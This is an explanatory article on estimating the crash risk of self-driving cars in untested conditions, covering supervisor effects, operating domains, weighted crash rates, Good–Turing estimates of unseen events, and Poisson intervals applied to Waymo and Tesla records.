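# Estimating the risk of self-driving systems in untested conditions, with and without a human supervisor

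## What the risk of a self-driving system is, and why a test record can misstate it

A self-driving system is the combination of sensors, computers and software that steers a road vehicle and controls its speed for long stretches of a trip. Companies have put such systems into private cars, where the owner usually has to watch the road, and into robotaxis, some of which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. A system's risk is the average harm its driving causes per mile. The usual evidence for that risk is a record of the system's crashes and the miles it has driven.

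A test record comes from particular streets, in particular weather, with one version of the software, and often with a person on board who is ready to take over. A developer, insurer or regulator usually wants to know how often the same system would crash in another place, or without that person. That rate can differ from the recorded one by a factor of a hundred or more, even if every crash and mile was recorded correctly.

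### Who drives and who watches

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a professional body of vehicle engineers. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a person could drive). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while a human driver watches the road, deals with whatever the system misses and remains responsible throughout. This is officially called partial driving automation, or more plainly, driver assistance.

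A system at Level 3 or above is called an automated driving system, or ADS. It does the whole driving task within stated conditions, and nobody has to watch the road. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over when the system prompts them, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. A feature for freeway traffic jams, for instance, might prompt the person to take over at a crash scene and steer around it. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over. If a component fails or conditions go beyond what the system can handle, it stops the car by itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

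The levels describe how the maker intends to divide the driving between the system and the human, not how well the system drives. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval of FSD (Supervised), makes this point about that system. FSD (Supervised) changes lanes, takes roundabouts and turns at intersections, but it is a Level 2 system because Tesla designed it for a driver who supervises. We therefore can't infer a system's crash rate without a supervisor from its level.

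A supervisor is a person who watches one car in real time and can intervene. SAE International reserves the verb "supervise" for Levels 1 and 2, but an employee whom a company puts in a car it hopes to run driverless does much the same job. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin began that way in June 2025, with about a dozen cars accompanied by human safety monitors, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). For reading a crash record, an owner, a test driver and a safety monitor all count as supervisors.

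Remote assistance is help given from a distance when a car requests it or an operator notices a problem. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops in front of a large object in its lane. A person elsewhere sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to continue. The ADS does all of the driving throughout. Someone who steers or brakes from afar is called a remote driver instead. A remote assistant can free a stuck car, but can do little about a pedestrian whom the ADS has failed to notice and the car will reach in two seconds.

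### Where the miles come from

Every system below Level 5 is designed to work only in certain conditions, which standards call its operational design domain (ODD). *Driving Automation Definitions*, Newly Possible's plain-language guide to the levels, gives the examples of one feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The ODD determines which hazards a risk assessor has to consider. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) borrowed the idea from driving and applied it to AI systems in general, arguing that the risks of a system without a defined ODD are too numerous to assess.

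An envelope lists the permitted conditions but not how often each one occurs. It may include heavy rain in both Phoenix and Miami, but a car will meet far more of it in Miami. An estimate of risk therefore needs the target conditions, meaning the conditions in which people will use the system and how often each occurs. It also needs the exposure behind the existing record, meaning the number of miles, or encounters with a given hazard, in which a crash could have happened, counted separately for each condition.

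A long test record can include few miles in a given condition. *Robotaxi Tesla* (TecnoAndroid, 2026), drawing on the company's published figures, reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove about 3.1 million miles without a human driver between 22 January and 18 October 2026, with no injuries. Of those miles, 862,000 were at night and 113,000 in rain. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the whole distance. The proportional share for the rainy miles is about a third of one crash, so an average human driver would probably have completed them without an injury too. The record is therefore almost no evidence of how safe the robotaxis are in rain, although it is encouraging about Texas in general.

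### Risk as a weighted sum

Risk, as Khlaaf defines it, combines the probability of a harmful event with its severity. Expected harm per mile is the rate of each kind of crash multiplied by the average harm of that kind, added up over all kinds. Because crashes vary widely in severity, a crash rate is hard to interpret unless it specifies which crashes it counts. Waymo, which runs a driverless ride-hailing service in several American cities, reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million driverless miles through June 2026, and 0.01 with a serious injury or a death. In 41% of the collisions for which it estimated the change in speed, that change was below one mile per hour.

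Once that definition is fixed, the overall crash rate *R* is a sum over conditions:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *w* is the share of miles driven in a condition, *r* is the crash rate in that condition, and the shares add up to 1. *R* can change even when the car has not, because the shares can change. A condition with a share of zero adds nothing to *R*, however dangerous it is. Waymo points out that the cities it serves have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271.3 million driverless miles contain almost no information about snow.

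*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a central problem for autonomous vehicles. It notes that a constant crash rate per mile suits a finished vehicle in an unchanging environment. If a company tests in one city and deploys in another, or tests in summer and deploys in winter, its vehicles will meet storms, road works and heavy traffic at different frequencies. A major software update can also change the rates *r* themselves.

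Human crash rates can vary widely between cities. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, after weighting the data towards the streets where its cars drive most. Some of that gap may reflect differences in how fully people report crashes. The rates for Waymo's own cars are much closer, at 0.56 in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco. The conditions that are hard for people evidently need not be the ones that are hard for a machine, so a machine's crash rate may not rise or fall from one city to the next in step with the human rate.

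### A worked example

Suppose a self-driving system drives in only two conditions, an ordinary one and a rare one, such as heavy rain at night. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Without intervention, the machine would crash 2 times per million miles in the ordinary condition and 300 times per million miles in the rare one. The rare condition makes up 1% of the test miles, but 10% of the miles in the place where the company wants to deploy. During testing, a supervisor in the car prevents 95% of the crashes that the machine alone would have had in each condition.

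The weighted sum gives the machine-alone crash rate for each mix of conditions, and multiplying by 0.05 gives the supervised crash rate:

- Machine alone, test mix: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 300 = 1.98 + 3.00 = 4.98
- Machine alone, target mix: 0.90 × 2 + 0.10 × 300 = 1.80 + 30.00 = 31.8
- Supervised, test mix: 0.05 × 4.98 = 0.249
- Supervised, target mix: 0.05 × 31.8 = 1.59

| Crashes per million miles | Test mix | Target mix |
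|---|---|---|
| With a supervisor | 0.249 | 1.59 |
| Machine alone | 4.98 | 31.8 |

From its test record, the company can estimate only the rate of 0.249 crashes per million miles, or about one crash every four million miles. Without the supervisor and in the target conditions, the rate is 31.8, or about one crash every 31,000 miles. The record therefore understates the driverless target risk about 128-fold. Removing the supervisor accounts for a factor of 20 (4.98 ÷ 0.249), and changing the conditions accounts for a factor of 6.4 (31.8 ÷ 4.98). The two factors multiply this neatly because the supervisor in this example is equally good in both conditions, which real supervisors may not be.

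American drivers had about 3.3 police-reported crash involvements per million miles in 2022, according to earlier research quoted by Waymo. If the crashes in the example were of that kind, the crash rate in the test record would be one-thirteenth of the human rate, while the driverless service's rate in the target conditions would be nearly 10 times the human rate. Correcting for only one of the two changes still leaves a large error. An analyst who allows for the missing supervisor but keeps the test mix gets 4.98 crashes per million miles, which is too low by a factor of 6.4. Adjusting the mix without allowing for the missing supervisor gives 1.59, which is too low by a factor of 20.

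The rare condition accounts for 1% of the test miles but 60% of the crashes that the machine alone would have over all the test miles. In the target mix, it accounts for 94% of the machine's crashes. Yet a million supervised test miles include only 10,000 in the rare condition, with an expected 0.15 crashes. Most test fleets of that size would see no crash in the rare condition, and a record of no crashes over so few miles is compatible with a wide range of true rates.

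### The same two gaps in real records

The ratio of 128 comes from the chosen numbers, and real systems will have other ratios. The error can also be in the opposite direction. If a company tests on its hardest streets and then deploys in quiet suburbs, its record overstates the effect of conditions. But both gaps appear in published data.

Tesla's dossier reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD (Supervised), depending on the type of road, than in its cars under manual driving with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The company attributes these figures partly to the driver's ability to take over, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) likewise treats the safety of FSD (Supervised) as depending on both the software and the human's ability to monitor and intervene. The comparison is fair as a claim about a car and its driver together, but it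 does not show how the software would perform alone. Tesla also acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the complexity of the situation, all of which may influence when drivers switch the system on. The owners' choices therefore determine the mix of conditions in which the system is tested, and nobody outside the company can readily reconstruct that mix.

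A test record that combines supervised and unsupervised miles is even harder to interpret. In December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, pointed out that it was unclear whether this total combined the two kinds of driving. In the worked example, a fleet that drove half its test miles with a supervisor and half without would record 2.61 crashes per million miles, which is neither the supervised nor the unsupervised rate.

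The great advantage of Waymo's record is that it is driverless, which avoids the supervisor problem. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the company's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The result is strong evidence about driverless cars in those four cities, but the institute's president qualified it with the words "on a limited scale", and it doesn't show how safe the cars would be in other conditions.

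### The order of work

The example also shows the order in which an assessor should work. The first step is to specify the claim, including the software version, the human's role, the conditions and how often each occurs, and which crashes count. The assessor can then tally miles and crashes by condition, keeping supervised and driverless miles apart, and calculate rates with a margin of error. If a supervisor was present, the assessor must next estimate how often the supervisor prevented a crash, in order to work back from the recorded 0.249 towards the 4.98 that the machine would have had alone. The assessor should check remote assistance separately, since a few assistants may serve many cars.

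The next step is to reweight the rates from the test mix of conditions to the target mix, which raises the estimate from 4.98 to 31.8 crashes per million miles. This is easy once the rates are known, but finding the rate in the rare condition is hard, and simulation and track tests may have to make up for missing miles. The decision about deployment should come last, because it depends on whether the company proposes to use a supervisor. In the example, the same system on the same roads crashes 1.59 times per million miles with a supervisor and 31.8 times without one, so a regulator could reasonably allow the supervised service and refuse the driverless one.

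## Specifying the system, the human role and the operating conditions

We can't test the claim that a self-driving system is "safer than humans" unless we specify which version of the system is driving, whether a person is supervising it, where and in what weather the car drives, which crashes count, and which human drivers it is compared with. Otherwise, a company could choose these details after seeing its own record, and almost any record would then support the claim. An assessor's first job is to fix them before looking at the record.

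### From a slogan to a testable claim

Here is one way to rewrite the slogan, with invented details:

> During its first year of service in the target city, release 7.2 of the software, running on the 2026 car with its original sensors, will have fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers of passenger cars on the same streets at the same hours. Nobody will sit in the driver's seat, and at least one remote assistant will be on duty for every 20 cars. The service will run in all weather except snow and ice, with about 10% of its miles in heavy rain at night.

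The claim specifies the software release and the sensors because an update or a cheaper camera could change the crash rate, and the miles driven before the change would then be evidence about a different car. It specifies that the driver's seat is empty because a supervisor can make a large difference, a factor of 20 in the earlier worked example.

The choice of outcome matters just as much. Waymo's rate for crashes with any injury is dozens of times its rate for crashes with a serious injury or death, so a company that quotes a rate needs to say which outcome it counts. The self-driving and human rates also need to use the same definition. If the company counts every contact its sensors detect but takes the human rate from police records, its system will look worse than it is, because people don't report many of their minor crashes.

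By Waymo's estimates, a self-driving system with 3 injury crashes per million miles would be safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix.

*A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy example to show why a safety claim has to include the conditions. A car drives one mile from the Empire State Building to Times Square at 6 p.m. on a weekday, through crowds of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and doesn't crash. A standard formula based on mileage alone gives an upper limit, with 90% confidence, of 90 million deaths per 100 million miles. The limit is absurdly high because one mile is so little evidence. The formula would give the same limit for a mile on the same route at 3 a.m., when the streets are empty. Weng and colleagues conclude that a safety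 measure has to specify both where the vehicle is safe and how safe it is there.

Unlike the slogan, the rewritten claim can be tested and found false. A small difference in the number of crashes may be due to chance, so the company should also state in advance how many miles of driving it will record before judging the claim and how confident it must be in the result.

### What to measure

To check such a claim, an assessor needs the following information about the test miles and, as far as anyone can forecast it, the target miles.

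| What to measure | Why it changes the estimate |
|---|---|
| Road type | A freeway has few pedestrians and no ordinary junctions, but a crash there happens at higher speed. |
| Weather | Rain and fog shorten the distance at which sensors work, and ice lengthens the braking distance. |
| Light | Cameras pick up less in the dark, and a low sun can dazzle them. |
| Traffic | A mile in dense traffic contains more chances of a collision than a mile on an empty road. |
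| Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists can suffer serious injuries at speeds that would only dent a car. |
| Local rules and customs | Places differ in their rules for school buses, for example, and in how drivers take turns at junctions. |
| Miles in each condition | Ten crashes in rain are alarming after 100,000 rainy miles and reassuring after 100 million. |
| Software and hardware version | Miles with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. |
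| Human role and staffing | A supervisor prevents some crashes, and the number of cars per remote assistant affects how long a car waits for help. |
| Interventions | Some of them prevented a crash, and the machine-alone crash rate has to include those crashes. |
| Severity | A scraped bumper and a death each count as one crash. |

Terms such as "heavy rain" also need numerical definitions, or two companies may log the same shower differently. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines heavy rain for an automated parking system as at least 7.7 millimetres an hour. It also divides fog into five grades by visibility, with the densest below 60 metres.

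### How standards describe the operating envelope

Companies can use an existing list of conditions. BSI, the British standards body, published one in 2020 as PAS 1883, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) drew on it for an international standard, ISO 34503. *PAS 1883* (2025) is now a guide to applying ISO 34503.

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) arranges operating conditions as a tree with three main branches. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions and road surfaces. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and the car's data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. Each branch divides further. For example, weather includes rainfall, which is divided by intensity.

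Under ISO's (2022) draft of the standard, a company that permits a broad condition in the tree also permits everything below it, so an envelope that includes "rain" includes a cloudburst. If the car can only cope with light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, the company has to say so. One condition can also depend on another. In the draft's example, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain. The draft leaves the role of the human driver or dispatcher out of the definition of the envelope, so two services with identical envelopes can differ in whether anybody is watching. A claim therefore has to specify the human role separately.

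ISO 34503 is mainly for systems at Levels 3 and 4. OpenODD (ASAM, 2025) also covers driver assistance, and it describes the envelope in files that a computer can read. ASAM, an association that sets standards for automotive development tools, released it in April 2025. According to an earlier ASAM concept paper, one purpose of OpenODD is to let engineers check whether a recorded drive or a simulated scenario was inside the envelope.

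Whoever writes an envelope also has to decide whether it includes conditions that nobody listed. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a restrictive definition, which includes only the listed conditions, from a permissive one, which includes everything except the listed exclusions. If nobody thought of delivery robots, a street full of them is outside a restrictive envelope but inside a permissive one. The restrictive definition is more cautious, but it only helps on the road if the car can detect unlisted conditions.

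### Why permitted conditions need frequencies

An assessor can use a list of permitted conditions to identify the relevant crash rates, but not to weight them. In the earlier worked example, the machine-alone crash rate rose more than sixfold from the test mix of conditions to the target mix, although the car and its permitted conditions stayed the same.

ISO 34503 calls the conditions in which people will use a system the target operational domain, but this too is a set of conditions that doesn't include how often each one occurs. ASAM's concept paper lists finding out how often a scenario occurs as one of a data scientist's needs, because it helps them decide how much the results for that scenario should count. But the paper makes probabilities an optional part of the language, so an envelope can be complete without them.

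Even knowing the share of miles in each condition may not be enough, because conditions can overlap. Suppose 10% of the target miles are in heavy rain and 30% are at night. The share in heavy rain at night could be anywhere from zero, if heavy rain falls only by day, to 10%, if it falls only at night. In the worked example, the crash rate is 300 per million miles in heavy rain at night and 2 otherwise, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 2 to 31.8 per million miles.

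Published records often have the same defect. TecnoAndroid reported separate totals for the night miles and rainy miles driven by Tesla's driverless robotaxis, so anywhere from none to all of the rainy miles could have been at night.

### Too many combinations to test

To avoid the problem, an assessor could count miles separately for every combination of conditions. This is easy for a small envelope, but each added factor multiplies the number of combinations. Shakeri (2024), in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*, combines three types of road with day and night to get six combinations. The parking system of Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance has two levels of vehicle lighting, five of ambient light, three of rain, five of fog, three of snow and three of speed, which makes 1,350 combinations, excluding other traffic.

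Ten factors with five levels each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. If Waymo's 271 million driverless miles were spread evenly over them, each combination would have about 28 miles. At Waymo's average rate, the expected number of injury crashes in 28 miles is about 0.00002, so a crash-free record for a single combination is almost no evidence that the system is safe in those conditions.

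The calculation exaggerates the difficulty in some ways. Many combinations never occur, such as heavy snow in a heatwave, and others make no difference to the driving. An assessor can also look at a few factors at a time. Any two of the ten factors have only 25 combinations, so if the miles are evenly spread, each combination has 10.8 million. Any three have 125 combinations, with 2.2 million miles each. An assessor could learn a good deal from a record of that size about how rain and darkness act together. With five factors, each combination has only about 87,000 miles, or roughly 0.06 expected injury crashes.

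Most real miles also fall in a few ordinary combinations of conditions, and many other combinations have none. Simulation can cover far more combinations than driving can, but only those that somebody has thought to build.

### Four kinds of untested condition

A deployed car will meet conditions with little or no record behind them, for four different reasons.

Some conditions are permitted but rare, such as dense fog in a city that has it twice a year. The assessor knows about them and can usually estimate their frequency from weather records or traffic counts. Only the crash rate in these conditions is missing, and more driving or track tests can help estimate it.

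A new combination of familiar factors is harder to notice, because the car may have a good record with each factor separately. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person may be a pedestrian about to cross, and the car should stop, wait and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car has to stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A car that has encountered thousands of pedestrians, poles and stop signs may still get this wrong.

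A car can also leave its operating envelope by accident, as when light rain turns into a cloudburst halfway through a trip. According to ISO, no practical definition of an envelope will cover everything a car may meet, so the system needs a way to fall back safely when it is outside. Giving these conditions a weight of zero because the company has forbidden them would understate the risk. If a car spends 0.1% of its miles outside the envelope, at 2,000 crashes per million miles, those miles add 2 crashes per million to the overall rate. In the worked example, that is as many as the machine alone would have in ordinary conditions.

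Finally, there are conditions that nobody has yet imagined. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to crossing fighter jets, a condition few engineers would have listed. Such a condition has no row in the table of miles, so it has no crash rate or share.

Skoglund and colleagues describe the usual practice of excluding the least likely situations, on the grounds that hazards among them are too improbable to pose an unreasonable risk. This is reasonable if the total probability of the excluded situations is small. An assessor can estimate that total without knowing what those situations are.

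### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a fleet has logged 5,000 unusual events, and analysts have sorted them into types, such as "mattress in the lane" or "police officer directing traffic against the lights". Raw frequencies assign all of the probability to types already in the log and none to anything else, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a better method while working on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), and Good published it in 1953. The probability that the next event will be of an unseen type is approximately

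*f*₁ / *n*

where *f*₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once and *n* is the number of events. If 200 types have occurred once in 5,000 events, the estimate is 200 ÷ 5,000, or 4%.

To see why this works, we can remove one event from the log at random. Its type will be missing from the other 4,999 events only if that type occurred exactly once, and the chance of picking such an event is 200 in 5,000, or 4%. The next event on the road has almost the same chance of being a new type, because it is compared with 5,000 logged events instead of 4,999. If the fleet meets an unusual event every 1,000 miles, it can expect a new type about every 25,000 miles.

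The estimate has a margin of error. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which is about AI systems in general, gives a standard upper limit on the true probability:

*f*₁ / *n* + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / *n*)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. For 5,000 events and a δ of 5%, the added term is 7.1 percentage points, so the limit is about 11%. Reducing the added term to one point would take about 255,000 events. The limit is so cautious because it holds for any distribution of probabilities over the types. It is valid for only one check, made after a number of events chosen in advance. A team that plans to check 100 times has to replace 4/δ with 400/δ, which raises the added term at 5,000 events to 10.2 points.

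The method assumes that the events are independent draws from one unchanging mix. A flood that makes 40 cars log the same event on one night breaks this assumption. That type of event is then counted as seen 40 times, although the flood happened only once, and the estimate comes out too low. The 4% also reflects the roads and season in which the fleet collected its log, so it may be quite wrong for a new city.

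The estimate also depends on how finely the analysts divide events into types. It is 100% if they treat every event as unique and close to zero if they put everything under "obstruction", so they should fix the categories before counting. The log must also be complete, which is doubtful if it relies on the car to recognise surprises, because, as Koopman warns, machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

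A type of condition that has occurred only once is not well tested either, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to conditions with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. This is closer to what a safety assessor wants to know.

### Why a long tail slows improvement

The 4% is a total that might be spread over forty unseen types or forty thousand, and the number of types greatly affects how quickly a company can reduce it. Suppose the company fixes every type of event after meeting it once. If there are 100 equally likely types, 5,000 events will almost certainly reveal all of them. If there are 100,000, the same 5,000 events leave about 95% of the probability on types the company has never met, and it takes about 69,000 events in total to bring that share down to 50%.

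In practice, a few types are common and very many are rare, a pattern known as a long or heavy tail. In some such distributions, the unseen share falls only with the square root of the number of events. Starting from 4% after 5,000 events, the company would need 20,000 events to reach 2%, 80,000 to reach 1% and 8 million to reach 0.1%. Early fixes remove common problems, while later ones remove problems that might not have recurred for years.

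Koopman made an early version of this argument in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), where he warned that with a heavy tail of surprises, repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that a company might not be able to afford to find enough of the unknown hazards, even if it had dealt with every known one. In his more recent essay, Koopman also doubts that a fix always works. He cites a *Wired* article from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

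There is little direct evidence on how heavy the tail is. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that a heavy-tailed curve fits the random variation in how both humans and automated systems drive. They blame unrealistic collision rates in simulations largely on models that represent this tail badly. But their result concerns driving behaviour rather than types of unusual event, so it supports Koopman's premise only indirectly.

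Koopman's argument is better as an explanation of why progress slows than as a forecast of how dangerous the cars will be. He accepts that nobody needs to catch every rare case as long as the remaining risk is tolerable, but he thinks that point is "easily a decade away". He bases that figure on judgement, not calculation. Waymo's low injury rate shows that a driverless service can meet many rare events and still seldom crash, although Koopman would give its remote assistants part of the credit.

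The crash risk from new types of event depends on how often they occur and how the car responds, but the Good–Turing estimate covers only how often they occur. If a fleet has 1,000 unusual events per million miles and 4% are of unseen types, it will meet 40 such events. These add 0.4 crashes per million miles if one in 100 ends in a crash, and 0.04 if one in 1,000 does.

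## Estimating a crash rate from driverless miles

Crash records are easiest to interpret when they come from miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat, because the crash rate doesn't have to be adjusted for a supervisor's effect. But when there are few crashes, the rate may depend heavily on chance, and comparable figures for human drivers are hard to find.

### From a count to a rate

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS comparison of Waymo with human drivers, counted 64 police-reportable crashes (the kind a person would normally report) in 49.957 million driverless miles. The crash rate is therefore 64 ÷ 49.957, or 1.28 crashes per million miles.

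With different luck, the same cars might have had 55 crashes or 75. To see how widely the count could vary, suppose that every mile carries the same small chance of a crash, whatever happened in the miles before it. If the true rate is λ crashes per million miles, a fleet that drives *n* million miles should expect λ*n* crashes, and the probability of exactly *k* crashes is

*P*(*k*) = (λ*n*)ᵏ × e^(−λ*n*) ÷ *k*!

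where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. This is the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events.

A 95% confidence interval contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. A fleet with a crash rate at the lower limit would have a 2.5% chance of 64 or more crashes, and one at the upper limit would have a 2.5% chance of 64 or fewer. These limits correspond to 49.3 and 81.7 expected crashes, or about 0.99 and 1.64 crashes per million miles. With *k* crashes, the margin of error is roughly 2/√*k* of the estimate, which is 25% for 64 crashes. Halving it requires four times as many crashes, and so about four times as many miles.

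### A record with no crashes

If a fleet has had no crashes, the formula shrinks to *P*(0) = e^(−λ*n*). The upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, λ*n* must be 3, and the limit is

λ = 3/*n*

In other words, a fleet with no crashes in *n* million miles can claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below 3/*n* per million.

Teslarati's *Tesla flexes incredible Robotaxi metric that skeptics will hate* (2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, told investors in July 2026 that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Even if we count that as no crashes, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 0.38, or 7.9 crashes per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the IIHS study, so Tesla's record was compatible with a car that crashes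 nearly twice as often as people do. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had a 21% chance of no crashes over that distance. It takes about 740,000 crash-free miles to bring the upper limit down to the human rate.

Tesla's record may also have included crashes by the IIHS definition, because "notable" has no agreed meaning. Elluswamy added that any reports were of others hitting stationary Tesla cars. The IIHS study counts such crashes if they are serious enough, and Waymo's car was stopped in 28 of the 64 Waymo crashes it counted. Excluding those 28 would lower Waymo's rate from 1.28 to 0.72.

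The human benchmark may be too high for Tesla as well. The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reported that in several cities Tesla offered rides only in less-trafficked neighbourhoods outside the centre. People probably crash less often there too. The same article put Tesla's total at 2.5 million paid miles, but all except the driverless miles had a safety monitor in the car.

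Tesla has since announced a million unsupervised miles, on 3 September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), but without a breakdown by city. Its figures to 18 October, which show 3.1 million driverless miles and no injuries, are much better evidence. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 0.97 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Tesla's estimate of about 2.9 for human drivers. If that estimate is fair, luck is a poor explanation for the clean record. But the benchmark is Tesla's own, and the result covers only injury crashes, not all police-reportable crashes.

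### How many miles it takes to prove a point about deaths

Deaths are so rare that, by the same arithmetic, cars would have to drive enormous distances to support a claim about their death rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to support three claims. They compared the cars with American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

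| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a record with no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20%, if it is about the same as the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

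The well-known figure of 275 million miles comes from solving the 3/*n* rule for *n*, which means dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It's a minimum because it assumes no deaths in those miles. After one death, the upper limit on the death rate becomes 4.74/*n*, and the car needs about 435 million miles to bring that limit down to the same 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires data on about 96 deaths, since 1.96/√96 is 0.2. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

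Over 11 billion miles, a car that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing the statistical test. Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles for this comparison, but over that distance the car would fail the test half the time. A car that is only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles for the same 80% chance.

All of these figures are calculated as if the human death rate were exactly known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for uncertainty in the human rate would further increase the number of miles needed.

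Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't prove cars safe before their release. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called this "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need only 14 years. He's right that a larger fleet would need fewer years, but it would still have to drive the same number of miles, and a company that released 100,000 cars to collect the evidence would be releasing them before it had the evidence meant to inform that decision.

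Waymo added about 50 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would take about 16 months to drive 275 million miles and 44 years to drive 8.8 billion. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to RAND's minimum of 275 million, but Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. At the rate RAND used for human drivers, only about three deaths would be expected over the same distance.

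### How IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers

For more common crashes, finding comparable crashes is now harder than accumulating enough miles, because companies had to report far more trivial events than people do.

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, so the reports covered only 977 separate incidents. The researchers then removed 239 that happened off public roads or under manual driving, or that weren't crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also removed two that were described in too little detail to judge, which left 736.

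For each of these, the researchers read the description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't carry a well-known company's name. A crash that set off an airbag always qualified, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene generally did not. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They classed 80 crashes as police-reportable and 79 as "maybe", and counted both groups, which together made up 22% of the 736.

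Of those 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo's cars, and 64 of the 89 happened with no driver. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies hadn't published their mileage. They took data on human drivers' crashes from police records in California, Arizona and Texas, and human mileage from the Federal Highway Administration. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways at the time, so the human figures exclude freeway crashes and miles.

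Filtering the crashes by severity reverses the comparison with human drivers. Before filtering, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate. After filtering, they had 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below it. The severity judgements are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the result, because Waymo would match the human rate only if 203 of the 372 crashes were police-reportable. If we drop the "maybe" cases, 25 crashes remain and Waymo's rate is 88% below the human one. Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68% of the reports they had classed as police-reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

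The results differ considerably between cities. The study gives confidence intervals only for the cities combined, but readers can use the Poisson method to calculate an interval for each city from the published counts.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 | −76% |
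| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 | −35% |
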